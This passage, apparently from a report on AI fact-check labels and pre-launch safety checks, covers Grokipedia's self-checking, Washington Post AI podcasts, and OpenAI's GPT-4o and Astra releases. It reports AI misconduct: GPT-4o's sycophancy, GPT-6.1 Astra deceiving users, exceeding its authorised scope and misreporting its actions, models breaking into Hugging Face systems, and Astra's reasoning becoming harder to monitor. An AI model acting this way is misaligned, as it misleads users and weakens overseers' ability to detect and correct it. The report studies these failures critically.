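Participants who looked at the links trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues expected this, because they treat checking up on someone as a sign of distrust. But participants chose when to look, so sceptical people may have looked more often, or the addresses may have disappointed them. When participants looked at random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Looking at an irrelevant link also had no visible effect on their trust in later answers. Participants rarely looked at links, so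 a publisher with poor citations would have lost only the extra trust that citations brought to the few answers people checked.

A much larger experiment found a similar pattern. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links increased trust and willingness to share the answer just as much when the links were broken, irrelevant or made up as when they were valid. Li and Aral call this a "veneer of rigor". Participants who trusted the answers more also spent less time on them.

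### Why a publisher may prefer to say less

The evidence is mixed on whether a publisher gains by giving details. Disclosure models imply that it does, because they assume readers are suspicious of silence. In *More Than Just Warnings*, Tang, Rohles and colleagues (2025) showed 537 participants an AI system's assessments of social media posts in different formats. Some saw a plain true-or-false verdict, and others saw the probability that the post was true. The more detailed indicators led to more nuanced opinions and made people more willing to use a fact-checking system. Whether the system assessed a post's content or its context, such as the source's reputation, affected how informative participants found the assessment but otherwise made little difference.

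Li and Aral tested another kind of detail by colouring parts of an answer to show how confident the AI was, with orange for low confidence and green for high. Compared with an unmarked answer, trust fell when participants saw only orange, and fell by less when they saw both colours.

The two results are compatible, because Tang and colleagues asked about the fact-checking tool while Li and Aral asked about the text. People may value a detailed tool and still trust a text less once the tool shows them which parts are doubtful. Li and Aral's result is more relevant to a publisher whose main concern is trust in its articles. The label "9 of 11 claims match a public source" draws attention to the two that don't, which "AI fact-checked" avoids. Participants who saw Li and Aral's unmarked answers did not know that confidence marks existed, so they had no reason to trust the answers less for lacking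 them. Most readers of a process label are in the same position, because they have never seen the verdict that the publisher could have printed.

### What readers infer from a missing label

Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled items. According to Wack and Warren's summary of a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Researchers call this the *implied truth effect*. Readers apparently take a missing warning as a sign that an item has passed a check.

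Some increase in belief in unlabelled headlines is justified. Suppose that half of 1,000 headlines are false and that fact-checkers label 100 of the 500 false ones. The 900 unlabelled headlines include all 500 true ones, so about 56% of them are true, compared with 50% of all headlines. A reader who wrongly thinks that the fact-checkers examined everything and caught 400 of the false headlines would put that share at 83%. This reader reasons correctly but overestimates how much the fact-checkers covered.

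Wack and Warren cite other experiments that found the opposite side effect. Fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also made factual ones seem less credible. Warnings might therefore make unlabelled items look safer by comparison or make people warier of everything, presumably depending on whether readers think the unlabelled items have been through the same check.

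Badges for passing a check should have the opposite effect from warnings. If a site puts "AI fact-checked" on most of its articles, the few without it may look suspect, even if the checker never examined them. When the site's template prints the badge on every article, readers have no unlabelled articles on the site for comparison, so the badge can only affect how they judge the site against its competitors.

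### The evidence on process labels

Few experiments have directly tested process labels. None of those described above compared the same article with and without a bare "AI fact-checked" label, the kind a news site or an encyclopedia such as Grokipedia might use.

In the closest test in this group, Li and Aral showed some participants Google's explanation of its AI search, which describes how the system uses "high quality web results" to reduce errors. Like a process label, the explanation gives no result for the answer in question. On average it changed neither trust nor willingness to share. It did raise both among people who had never used generative AI, and it made people without a college degree more willing to share the answers. If process labels work the same way, they would persuade mainly the readers with the least experience of AI errors. But a paragraph of explanation differs from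 a two-word badge, which people can take in at a glance.

Tang and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report mixed evidence on marking content as "fact-checked", and say the marks have little or even adverse effect where partisanship is high. Their sources include a meta-analysis of attempts to debunk misinformation, so much of this evidence probably concerns full corrections rather than marks alone. In the survey of npm contributors, many took badges as a sign of quality, which suggests that badges may influence them. But the survey recorded what they said about badges in general, not whether a badge changed their judgement of a particular package.

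Tavares and Casanova (2025) registered a trial, *Effects of Fact-Checker Label and National Stereotypes on Perceived News Credibility*, in October 2025. They planned to show about 320 students a true story about corruption in Sweden or Rwanda, and then tell them that either an AI or a team of people had fact-checked it and confirmed it as true. The trial can compare trust in AI and human checkers, but it cannot measure whether the label makes the story more believable, because every participant receives the verdict "confirmed as true" and rates their belief in the story before hearing about the fact-check. The registry entry contains no results.

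The indirect evidence suggests that a process label could raise trust somewhat, because people respond to citations that they do not look at and that may support nothing. It does not show how large the effect would be, or whether readers would disregard the label once they learned how the publisher uses it. An experiment could give people the same article with no label, a process label ("AI fact-checked"), or an outcome label ("9 of 11 claims match a public source"), and tell half of each group that the publisher releases every article whatever the verdict. If readers discount badges as the theory predicts, this information would cancel any gain from the process label. It would affect trust in the outcome label much less, because those readers can already see the verdict.

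## Fact-check labels in AI-written reference works and news

Many articles on Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, have the line "Fact-checked by Grok" near the top, with a note of how long ago the check took place. Grok, the AI model that does the checking, also writes the articles. Elon Musk's company xAI, Grok's developer, launched the site on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. It grew from about 885,000 articles at launch to more than 6 million by August 2026.

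### How Grokipedia makes and labels an article

Soon after the launch, Musk said on a podcast that xAI had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", according to Tuquero's (2025) review for PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. By Musk's account, Grok was to check facts as it wrote, researching the rest of the internet to fix Wikipedia's mistakes and add context.

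Grok changed some articles far more than others. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared 883,858 articles, or 99.8% of the site at launch, with Wikipedia. About 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. On a scale where 1 means the same content, these articles scored 0.90 on average and the rest scored 0.77. Some articles without the notice still copied Wikipedia word for word. The page on an Indian power station repeated a typo from the original, "Commissioned on 1996".

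The label gives the checker's name and the rough date of the check, but not which claims Grok tested, which sources it compared them with, what errors it found or what it changed. An article could have the same label whether Grok found no errors, found ten and fixed them, or found ten and left them. The label also does not show what happens to an article that fails, so readers cannot tell whether the check is binding.

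Some of the missing information was available elsewhere on the site, but only for some articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the adapted articles had a public log of Grok's changes to the Wikipedia text, but the others, which Grok had rewritten more heavily, had none. Grokipedia later added a public list of suggested corrections to each article, with Grok's decision on each.

### The sources behind the text

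A check can't be much better than the sources it relies on. Triedman and Mantzarlis rated Grokipedia's sources using two sets of ratings. One was a list in which Wikipedia's editors grade 880 frequently discussed websites from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". The other was a set of scores from 0 to 1 that combines ratings from several outside experts.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
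| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to sites that outside experts score 0.6 or higher | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Articles that cite a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the adaptation notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Wikipedia should do well on its own editors' list, but it also does better than Grokipedia on the outside scores. The figures for whole articles exaggerate the gap because Grokipedia's articles are much longer and so have more chances to cite a bad source. Only about 0.1% of Grokipedia's citations went to blacklisted sites, though these included 42 to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy site InfoWars. Most citations in both encyclopedias went to sources that neither the list nor the outside scores cover. Triedman does part-time contract work for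 Wikimedia Enterprise, which is connected to Wikipedia, but carried out this study independently.

*Epistemic Substitution* (2025), a later comparison of more recent articles, includes 200 pairs on core topics that its researchers collected in September 2026. In 88% of the pairs, academic works made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. This seems to conflict with Triedman and Mantzarlis, who counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sources and only two among Wikipedia's. But the top 100 account for only about a quarter of Grokipedia's citations, and the two studies used different articles. Grokipedia's articles are so long that it also had fewer citations per 1,000 words than Wikipedia, even though Triedman and Mantzarlis had found almost twice as many in total.

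None of these figures measures accuracy, because a source's quality doesn't determine whether each claim in it is true. But a fact-check that relies on poor sources is more likely to pass a false claim.

### Errors under the label

Tuquero found errors that even a simple check should have caught. Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist was largely a copy of Wikipedia's, but Grok had added that her father died in May 2021 and cited a ranking of Canadian indie rock songs from 2017, four years before the death. In the article about Monday, Grok kept almost all of Wikipedia's text but dropped its 22 references. Tuquero chose articles on a range of topics and did not estimate an error rate.

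PolitiFact's review also contained a false alarm, raised by a human fact-checker. It originally faulted Grokipedia for correctly stating that the physics prize traditionally comes first at the Nobel ceremony. PolitiFact removed the passage and added a dated note explaining the mistake, which is the kind of information that the label "Fact-checked by Grok" doesn't give readers.

Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, did a more thorough test by checking Grokipedia's article about him. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) counted 32 errors in the 5,600-word article, or one for every 175 words. The article had the fact-check label. He judged that Grok had made up only seven of the 32 details. His 700-word Wikipedia entry had no errors. Adair is a critic of the site and one biography is a tiny sample, but few readers are better placed to find the errors in it.

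A second labelled article merged Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, with a baseball player and coach of the same name who died in 2002. According to the article, he spent 19 years in the minor leagues, briefly managed the Chicago White Sox and then founded PolitiFact. This kind of error is hard to catch by checking one claim at a time, because nearly every claim may match a real source about one of the two men. The checker would also have to verify that the sources describe the same man.

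*LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia built from an AI model's own knowledge and compares its accuracy with that of Grokipedia, a competitor. The researchers used an AI to split articles into single factual claims and check each one against Wikipedia and web pages. Grokipedia's rate of false claims was more than twice LLMpedia's, although its wording was much closer to Wikipedia's. The check against Wikipedia could neither confirm nor refute 19.1% of Grokipedia's claims and 13.3% of LLMpedia's. The researchers were testing their own product against a competitor, and an AI grader can make mistakes. Still, a publisher could use the same procedure to produce an outcome label, since it gives a verdict on each claim.

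### Why one model in every role is a problem

Grok writes the articles, checks them and decides whether to accept corrections. A second check by the same model can catch slips, but it is much less likely to catch an error that comes from a false claim the model treats as true or from a source it treats as reliable.

Suppose a model writes a draft containing 100 false claims. In 80 of them it relied on a bad source or confused two people, and in the other 20 it made a slip, such as miscopying a date. When the same model checks the draft, it might catch 18 of the 20 slips but only 8 of the other 80 errors, or 26 in all. An independent checker that catches 60% of both kinds would catch 60 errors, even though it is worse at finding slips. A test that planted random slips in good text would wrongly rank the model above the independent checker.

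Grokipedia also cites Grok's own output. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok that X users had shared. One supported a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt. The user had begun by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok had described its findings as partly speculative. Grokipedia repeated one of them without that warning. If Grok checks the sentence against its citation, it is comparing its claim with an earlier version of its own.

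Readers can suggest corrections through a form, and Grok decides whether to accept them. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that Grok had also become the main source of suggestions, making more than three-quarters of them. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions, slightly less than the 70% it accepted from people.

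An acceptance rate does not show whether the decisions were right. In one case, Grok rejected as too minor its own suggestion about a politician's refusal to give an interview, an editorial judgement unrelated to accuracy. In another, it proposed adding that Musk had never been mentioned in the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, although a batch released the day before mentioned him several times. An independent reviewer could also get such cases wrong, but would be less likely to repeat the writer's mistake.

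### Speed, scale and a five-month stop

xAI's case for the method rests largely on what people cannot do. Musk promised that Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". No group of volunteers could promptly review 6 million long articles. In the site's first months, according to the Tow Center, the median suggestion received a decision in about three minutes. Grok also checks posts quickly on X, where Wack and Warren found a median delay of 59 seconds across 30,390 answers.

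Some of Grokipedia's critics see strengths in it. Adair thinks Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet and at adding balance, and notes that his Wikipedia entry contains no criticism of his work. Triedman and Mantzarlis found Grokipedia's account of one actress's career easier to read than Wikipedia's. An AI that finds new material for human editors to verify could be useful even if its own fact-checks are poor.

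The speed depended on xAI keeping the system running. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages. Before 24 April 2026, Grok had approved 76.5% of the factual corrections. After that date they found no decisions, and 13,002 suggestions were still waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the stop and found no changes to the text.

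This was a serious fault because a suggestion normally needed Grok's approval to enter an article. Once Grok stopped giving verdicts, correct suggestions were held back along with incorrect ones. A publisher that makes an automated check binding therefore needs someone who can act when the check stops working.

The public log had also become an unreliable measure of how Grok treats corrections. After an apparent mass rewrite of the site on 14 March, it listed many accepted corrections as rejected because the passages they referred to could no longer be found. For the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits now appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

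Edits resumed in late September. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, a newsletter from the publication Indicator, looked at the pages for ten countries whose leadership had changed during the pause. On 2 October, eight of the pages still named the wrong head of government. Britain's page still listed Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July and Wikipedia had recorded the change the same day. Pages on countries with no change of leader would have been more accurate, so this result is not an error rate for the whole site. But it shows that a fast checker can still leave a page out of date for months. Readers can tell from a time stamp that a check is old, but not which facts have changed since.

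Findings from Grokipedia's launch may not describe the current site. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compared the political slant of 1,394 pairs of articles, found that v0.2 was much less wordy than the first version. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) studied rewriting and framing but not factual correctness. None of the studies described here compares the same articles before and after a Grok fact-check, so none can show how much the check improves them.

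### Factually and the missing pastor

Unlike Grokipedia's label, which omits the verdict, the AI fact-checking site Factually publishes verdicts, but they can mislead readers about what it checked. A language model turns a user's question into search queries. The site runs up to three searches and passes the top nine pages to AI models, which write an article in the style of a fact-check.

In the false alarm about the Chicago pastor, these searches missed the news coverage. When a user asked who the pastor was, Factually answered that "no credible reporting in the provided materials" identified one. The article then discussed who might be promoting a "pastor-victim narrative", as though the failure to find coverage were evidence that the shooting was a rumour.

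Failing to find a report can be good evidence that something did not happen, but only if the search would probably have found a report had there been one. Let $s$ be the chance that the search finds coverage of a real event, and assume that nobody reports events that never happened. Finding nothing then changes the odds as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1-s).$$

If the odds start even and $s$ is 95%, a failed search lowers the probability that the event happened from 50% to about 5%. If $s$ is 20%, the probability falls only to 44%. Factually's readers don't know $s$, and a confident article with numbered citations may lead them to assume it is high. "We searched nine pages and found no report" would have been a more honest verdict and would have shown readers that they should keep looking.

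### How well current AI checkers perform

AI fact-checkers generally have trouble finding the right evidence. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Step-by-step reasoning and web search were not enough to make the models reliable, but they did better when the researchers gave them selected evidence.

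Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* notes that such results may not carry over to other fact-checkers' claims or to newer models. Most of the claims also predated the test, and models might do worse on breaking news, where there is less evidence to find. Full Fact found that several chatbots repeated false claims even after it had published articles debunking them.

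WIRED fact-checker Meghan Herbst reports a similar experience in *AI Just Isn't Right* (May 2026). She uses Google's AI Overviews to look up background facts such as statistics, quotes and news events, and estimates that they are wrong, and so unusable, about a third of the time. She bases this on daily use and warns that a precise figure is hard to give. AI Overviews are also quick search summaries, and a system that spends longer on each claim may do much better. The GPT-5.1 chatbots in He and colleagues' headline experiments, for example, were right considerably more often.

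When two systems contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so their disagreements set a minimum error rate even when no one knows the truth. In Renault and colleagues' study, Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both rated, so the less accurate of the two must have been wrong on at least 6.8%. The real rate could be much higher, because this comparison leaves out every post on which both made the same mistake.

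Some experts think AI has already overtaken people at fact-checking. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes an AI agent he built and left to check 82 photos from X overnight. After reading the results, he calls them far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do. Many of the checks relied on earlier fact-checks of the same or similar photos, which he regards as normal and valuable. Caulfield has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, so his judgement carries weight. But he was grading his own system, which he had tuned on a couple of hundred examples, and he does not give an error rate. Readers also can't infer much from an expert's good results about the check behind another site's label.

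Another approach is to have AI write the text and people decide whether it appears. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes her AI writer for Community Notes, the programme on X through which users add corrections to posts. A note appears only if enough raters with differing perspectives find it fair and accurate, so the people who approve the text are separate from the model that wrote it. Grokipedia's process lacks this separation. It is incomplete in Community Notes too, because X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

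### Human verification in newsrooms

Many news organisations promise that people will verify whatever AI produces. In guidance from 2023, the Associated Press tells its journalists to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material. A rule like this could work as a binding check if an editor had to confirm each fact before publication, but outsiders usually see only the policy and the finished article.

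Published mistakes show that some checks failed or never happened. In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such mistakes for the trade publication Press Gazette, including cases at the Mississippi Free Press and The New York Times. Because the list covers only published mistakes, it cannot show how often newsrooms catch AI errors before publication.

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) took a broader sample in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, running an AI-text detector on 186,000 articles from the websites of about 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. The detector classed about 9% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. They then examined 100 of the flagged articles by hand, and only five disclosed the use of AI. If those 100 were typical, probably between 2% and 11% of all the flagged articles disclosed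 it.

The audit is good evidence that newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI, but it could not establish whether anyone had checked the articles. A detector detects patterns in the wording, which an editor may leave almost untouched while confirming every name and figure. The 95 articles without a disclosure could include some that an editor verified line by line and others that nobody read before publication. The five disclosures don't show that anyone checked those articles either, because a newspaper can disclose its use of AI without verifying the result. Researchers would need the drafts, the editors' changes and a record of which facts somebody confirmed, and newspapers seldom publish any of these.

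## What happened when tests gave warnings before a launch

Outsiders rarely see both a test's verdict and the decision based on it. They can see both in a few cases, through a leaked internal review from The Washington Post and OpenAI's published accounts of its own launches.

### The Washington Post's AI podcasts

On 10 December 2025, The Washington Post announced "Your Personal Podcast", a feature of its mobile app that makes an audio briefing from the paper's articles based on the listener's reading history. According to *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025), one language model turns a story into a short script, a second checks it for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

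Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reported the results of the newspaper's internal review of the scripts before the launch. Testers marked each script as a pass, meaning publishable, or a fail. In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. The testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so some of the fails may have been false alarms. But even if half were, between 34% and 42% of the scripts would have been unfit to publish.

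The reviewers also concluded that further small changes to the prompts, the written instructions that steer the model, were unlikely to improve the results much without adding risk. The product review team still recommended release. It planned to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom and to label the podcasts as a work in progress that could contain errors. Tani does not name who gave final approval. The paper's chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla, and its head of product, Bailey Kattleman, announced the launch to staff.

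Tani (2025) had reported a few days earlier, in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, that staff found mistakes in the podcasts within 48 hours. Some were mispronunciations, but others were more serious, such as invented quotes or a source's opinion presented as the paper's own. One editor wanted to withdraw the feature immediately. Newsroom leaders acknowledged in an internal channel that the podcasts fell short of the paper's standards, as testers had already found.

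The Post's help page described the podcasts as an early beta (a trial version) and "not a traditional editorial podcast", and a note in the app advised listeners to verify the information against the source articles. The Post put no false badge on the podcasts, and listeners knew from these notices that errors were possible, but not how common they were. The same warning would be accurate whether one script in a hundred was wrong or two in three were. Kattleman's explanation to NPR that a second model vets the scripts was the nearest thing to a process label. If that model was already running during the tests, it let through many scripts that people then failed.

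The Post defended this as the way companies build digital products. A spokesperson told Tani that a beta comes before the real launch, which follows only if the product succeeds with customers. The internal review partly supports this defence, because it describes the pass/fail ratings as a way to get "the most comprehensive list of issues to examine". On that reading, the test was meant to find bugs, and nobody had promised to act on the overall failure rate. The Washington Post Guild, the union for the paper's staff, objected that the Post corrects errors in its stories and should not hold technology to a lower standard.

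Whether the beta was reasonable depends on how much harm a bad script does. Let $q$ be the share of scripts that are unfit, $V$ the value of a sound script and $L$ the harm from an unfit one. Publishing does more good than harm if

$$(1-q)\,V > q\,L, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{L}{V} < \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If we take the best of the three rounds at face value, $q$ is 0.68, and an unfit script must do less than half as much harm as a sound one does good for the launch to do more good than harm. If half the fails were false alarms, $q$ is 0.34, and the harm can be almost twice the benefit. A mispronounced name is probably within both limits and an invented quote in a newspaper's own product probably exceeds both, but the failure rates that Tani reported do not distinguish between these errors. The Post could also count what it learned from real listeners as a benefit, but it might have learned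 much of that from a smaller trial with volunteers.

In May 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom*, an interview with Khosla, still described the Post as experimenting with personalised AI podcasts. It would take another round of the same test to find out whether the scripts had improved, because the feature could have survived without better scripts.

### The GPT-4o update

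At the Post, the people who recommended release had a clear failing result. OpenAI had more ambiguous evidence in April 2025, when it was deciding whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Most of the test results looked good, and the warning came from a few people who could not say exactly what was wrong.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The updated model was sycophantic: it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday, the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

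OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the launch, offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which OpenAI compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which they informally call a "vibe check". Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it.

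OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few testers' impressions. It launched the update, mainly because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle change, so it made no special announcement, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little information.

The main fault was the tests' scope. They measured other things correctly, but nobody had built one for sycophancy. The A/B test was misleading because people tend to like being flattered. Suppose a developer considers 100 updates, of which 90 are sound and 10 are sycophantic, and users prefer the new version in 60% of the sound cases and 90% of the sycophantic ones. Then 54 sound updates and nine sycophantic ones pass. The share of sound updates falls from 90% before the test to 86% among those that pass, so a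 good A/B result slightly raises the chance that an update is sycophantic.

The training made the problem worse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also measured these ratings, so a model trained to collect approval was likely to do well in them, whatever else had changed. Other parts of the update may also have contributed, though each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

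It is harder to judge how much weight the testers' doubts deserved. By the time it published this account, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The more often testers had found something slightly off in earlier updates, the weaker the evidence from another such remark, and OpenAI does not give that history. The doubts also look clearer in hindsight. Even so, inconclusive doubts could have been useful, because the company could have delayed the update for a few days while somebody worked out what the testers had noticed.

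### Evaluations that block a launch and evaluations that track progress

The same account distinguishes two uses of an evaluation. A *blocking evaluation* has a standard that the model must meet before launch. In April 2025, these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as asking the model for help with a crime. A *tracking evaluation* produces a score that researchers compare from one model to the next. A bad score may influence later training but does not by itself delay the release. OpenAI was extending its tests of hallucination (inventing facts) and deception, but used them more for tracking than for blocking.

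In this report's terms, a blocking evaluation is a binding check and a tracking evaluation is an advisory one. But a company can call an evaluation "blocking" without saying who may override it or whether anyone records overrides, so the name alone does not show that the check is binding.

Developers have a good reason not to let every test block a launch. Suppose a model deceives users in 5% of the situations a test is meant to represent, and the developer blocks any model that does so in more than 6% of 200 trials. This acceptable model would fail about one time in five by chance alone. A new test may also have problems such as unrealistic scenarios or an unreliable grader, and researchers may need results from several models before they can choose a sensible limit. It is therefore natural for developers to track a new test's results for a while before using them to block launches.

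A test is sometimes still used only for tracking after the fault it measures has become important. Someone then sees a bad result, but nobody has to act on it. Readers of a system card can also mistake a tracking score for a condition of release, because both appear as numbers in the same document.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It would block one based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgement if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, consider an extra trial phase for volunteers, and explain the known limitations of its smaller updates.

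These promises brought behavioural problems closer to being grounds for blocking a launch, rather than just something to track, but they did not specify how bad a result or how strong a doubt would have to be to block one. Such a promise requires no sacrifice until a model that customers would like fails on behaviour. OpenAI faced that situation almost 17 months later.

### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

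OpenAI already had a written rule for the most dangerous abilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, since it could do damage without being released.

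In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's leadership appoints a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk or act without the group. The board of directors can reverse that decision. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning internally and, for major releases, to publish its own reasons for going ahead. As written, this process is close to a binding check with a recorded override.

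The rule had its first real test at this level in 2026 with Astra, a model that OpenAI was about to release.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that some of its models broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses some work on it |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week training pause and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
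| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, led to a separate pause. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened and then stopped training new models for two weeks to improve its internal safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the same reason for the pause. A real-world accident therefore caused this pause, not the evaluation of Astra.

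OpenAI responded to the evaluation by announcing stricter security for Astra and pausing any internal activity with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. It described these measures in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the day after it reached its conclusion. At that point, OpenAI suspected, but had not yet established, that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading AI developer had committed to slowing down one of its own models over cyber risk before.

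Some Astra training and testing continued because it already met the new requirements, although the framework seems to describe a complete halt. OpenAI could argue that it had met the framework's condition for continuing, since it had now specified the necessary safeguards. But the 2025 framework has no list of safeguards for Critical models to compare them with. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

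### What the delay cost

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a figure for the cost. On 18 August, many Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

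OpenAI also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, while other functions reached the public sooner. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations received the model on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow within days.

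The delay to the release itself was therefore short, with less than four weeks between the first public warning and the launch. A short delay does not make the check a formality, because the framework was never meant to forbid powerful models permanently. A developer that finds a danger, adds protection and then releases the model has followed the rule. The check's value depends on whether that protection was good enough.

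OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, describes Astra as the company's first Critical model and as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An aligned model behaves as its developer intends, for instance by staying within the limits of a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces that were designed to provoke mistakes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks. Astra made such mistakes in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%. With written rules about when to ask the user for permission, which the models have by default, the figures were 3.0% and 8.0%.

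The overview also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for detecting misbehaviour than Sol's had been. OpenAI released Astra despite this warning, reasoning that it was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. The system card says that OpenAI will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. Under that policy, a measure that had only been tracked could block a launch.

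Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that a test with no observed failures does not show that a model will behave reliably elsewhere.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a chance to keep its 2025 promise with the next version. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) attributes the quote in its title to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

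*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it accurately reported its actions. These faults can be more harmful together, because if a model exceeds its instructions and hides it, the user may not know there is damage to undo.

In April 2025, deception was one of the things OpenAI mostly tracked. Poor results on deception later helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The verdict also went against other evidence about the model, as OpenAI had promised it sometimes would. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels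 new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model had been due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

The cancellation is better evidence of a working check than the Astra delay. After a delay, the company may still release the same model a few weeks later, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of that time it would have needed anyway to finish the product. A cancellation changes what the company releases, and the failing verdict caused this one unless OpenAI had an unstated reason to drop the model.

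One cancellation isn't enough to show how often OpenAI acts on a failing verdict. Nobody outside the company has a list of its models and their verdicts like the one Johnston found for the stories at Acutus. If five models had failed the same tests and OpenAI had launched four of them anyway, the public record could look the same as it does now.

### A company that judges itself

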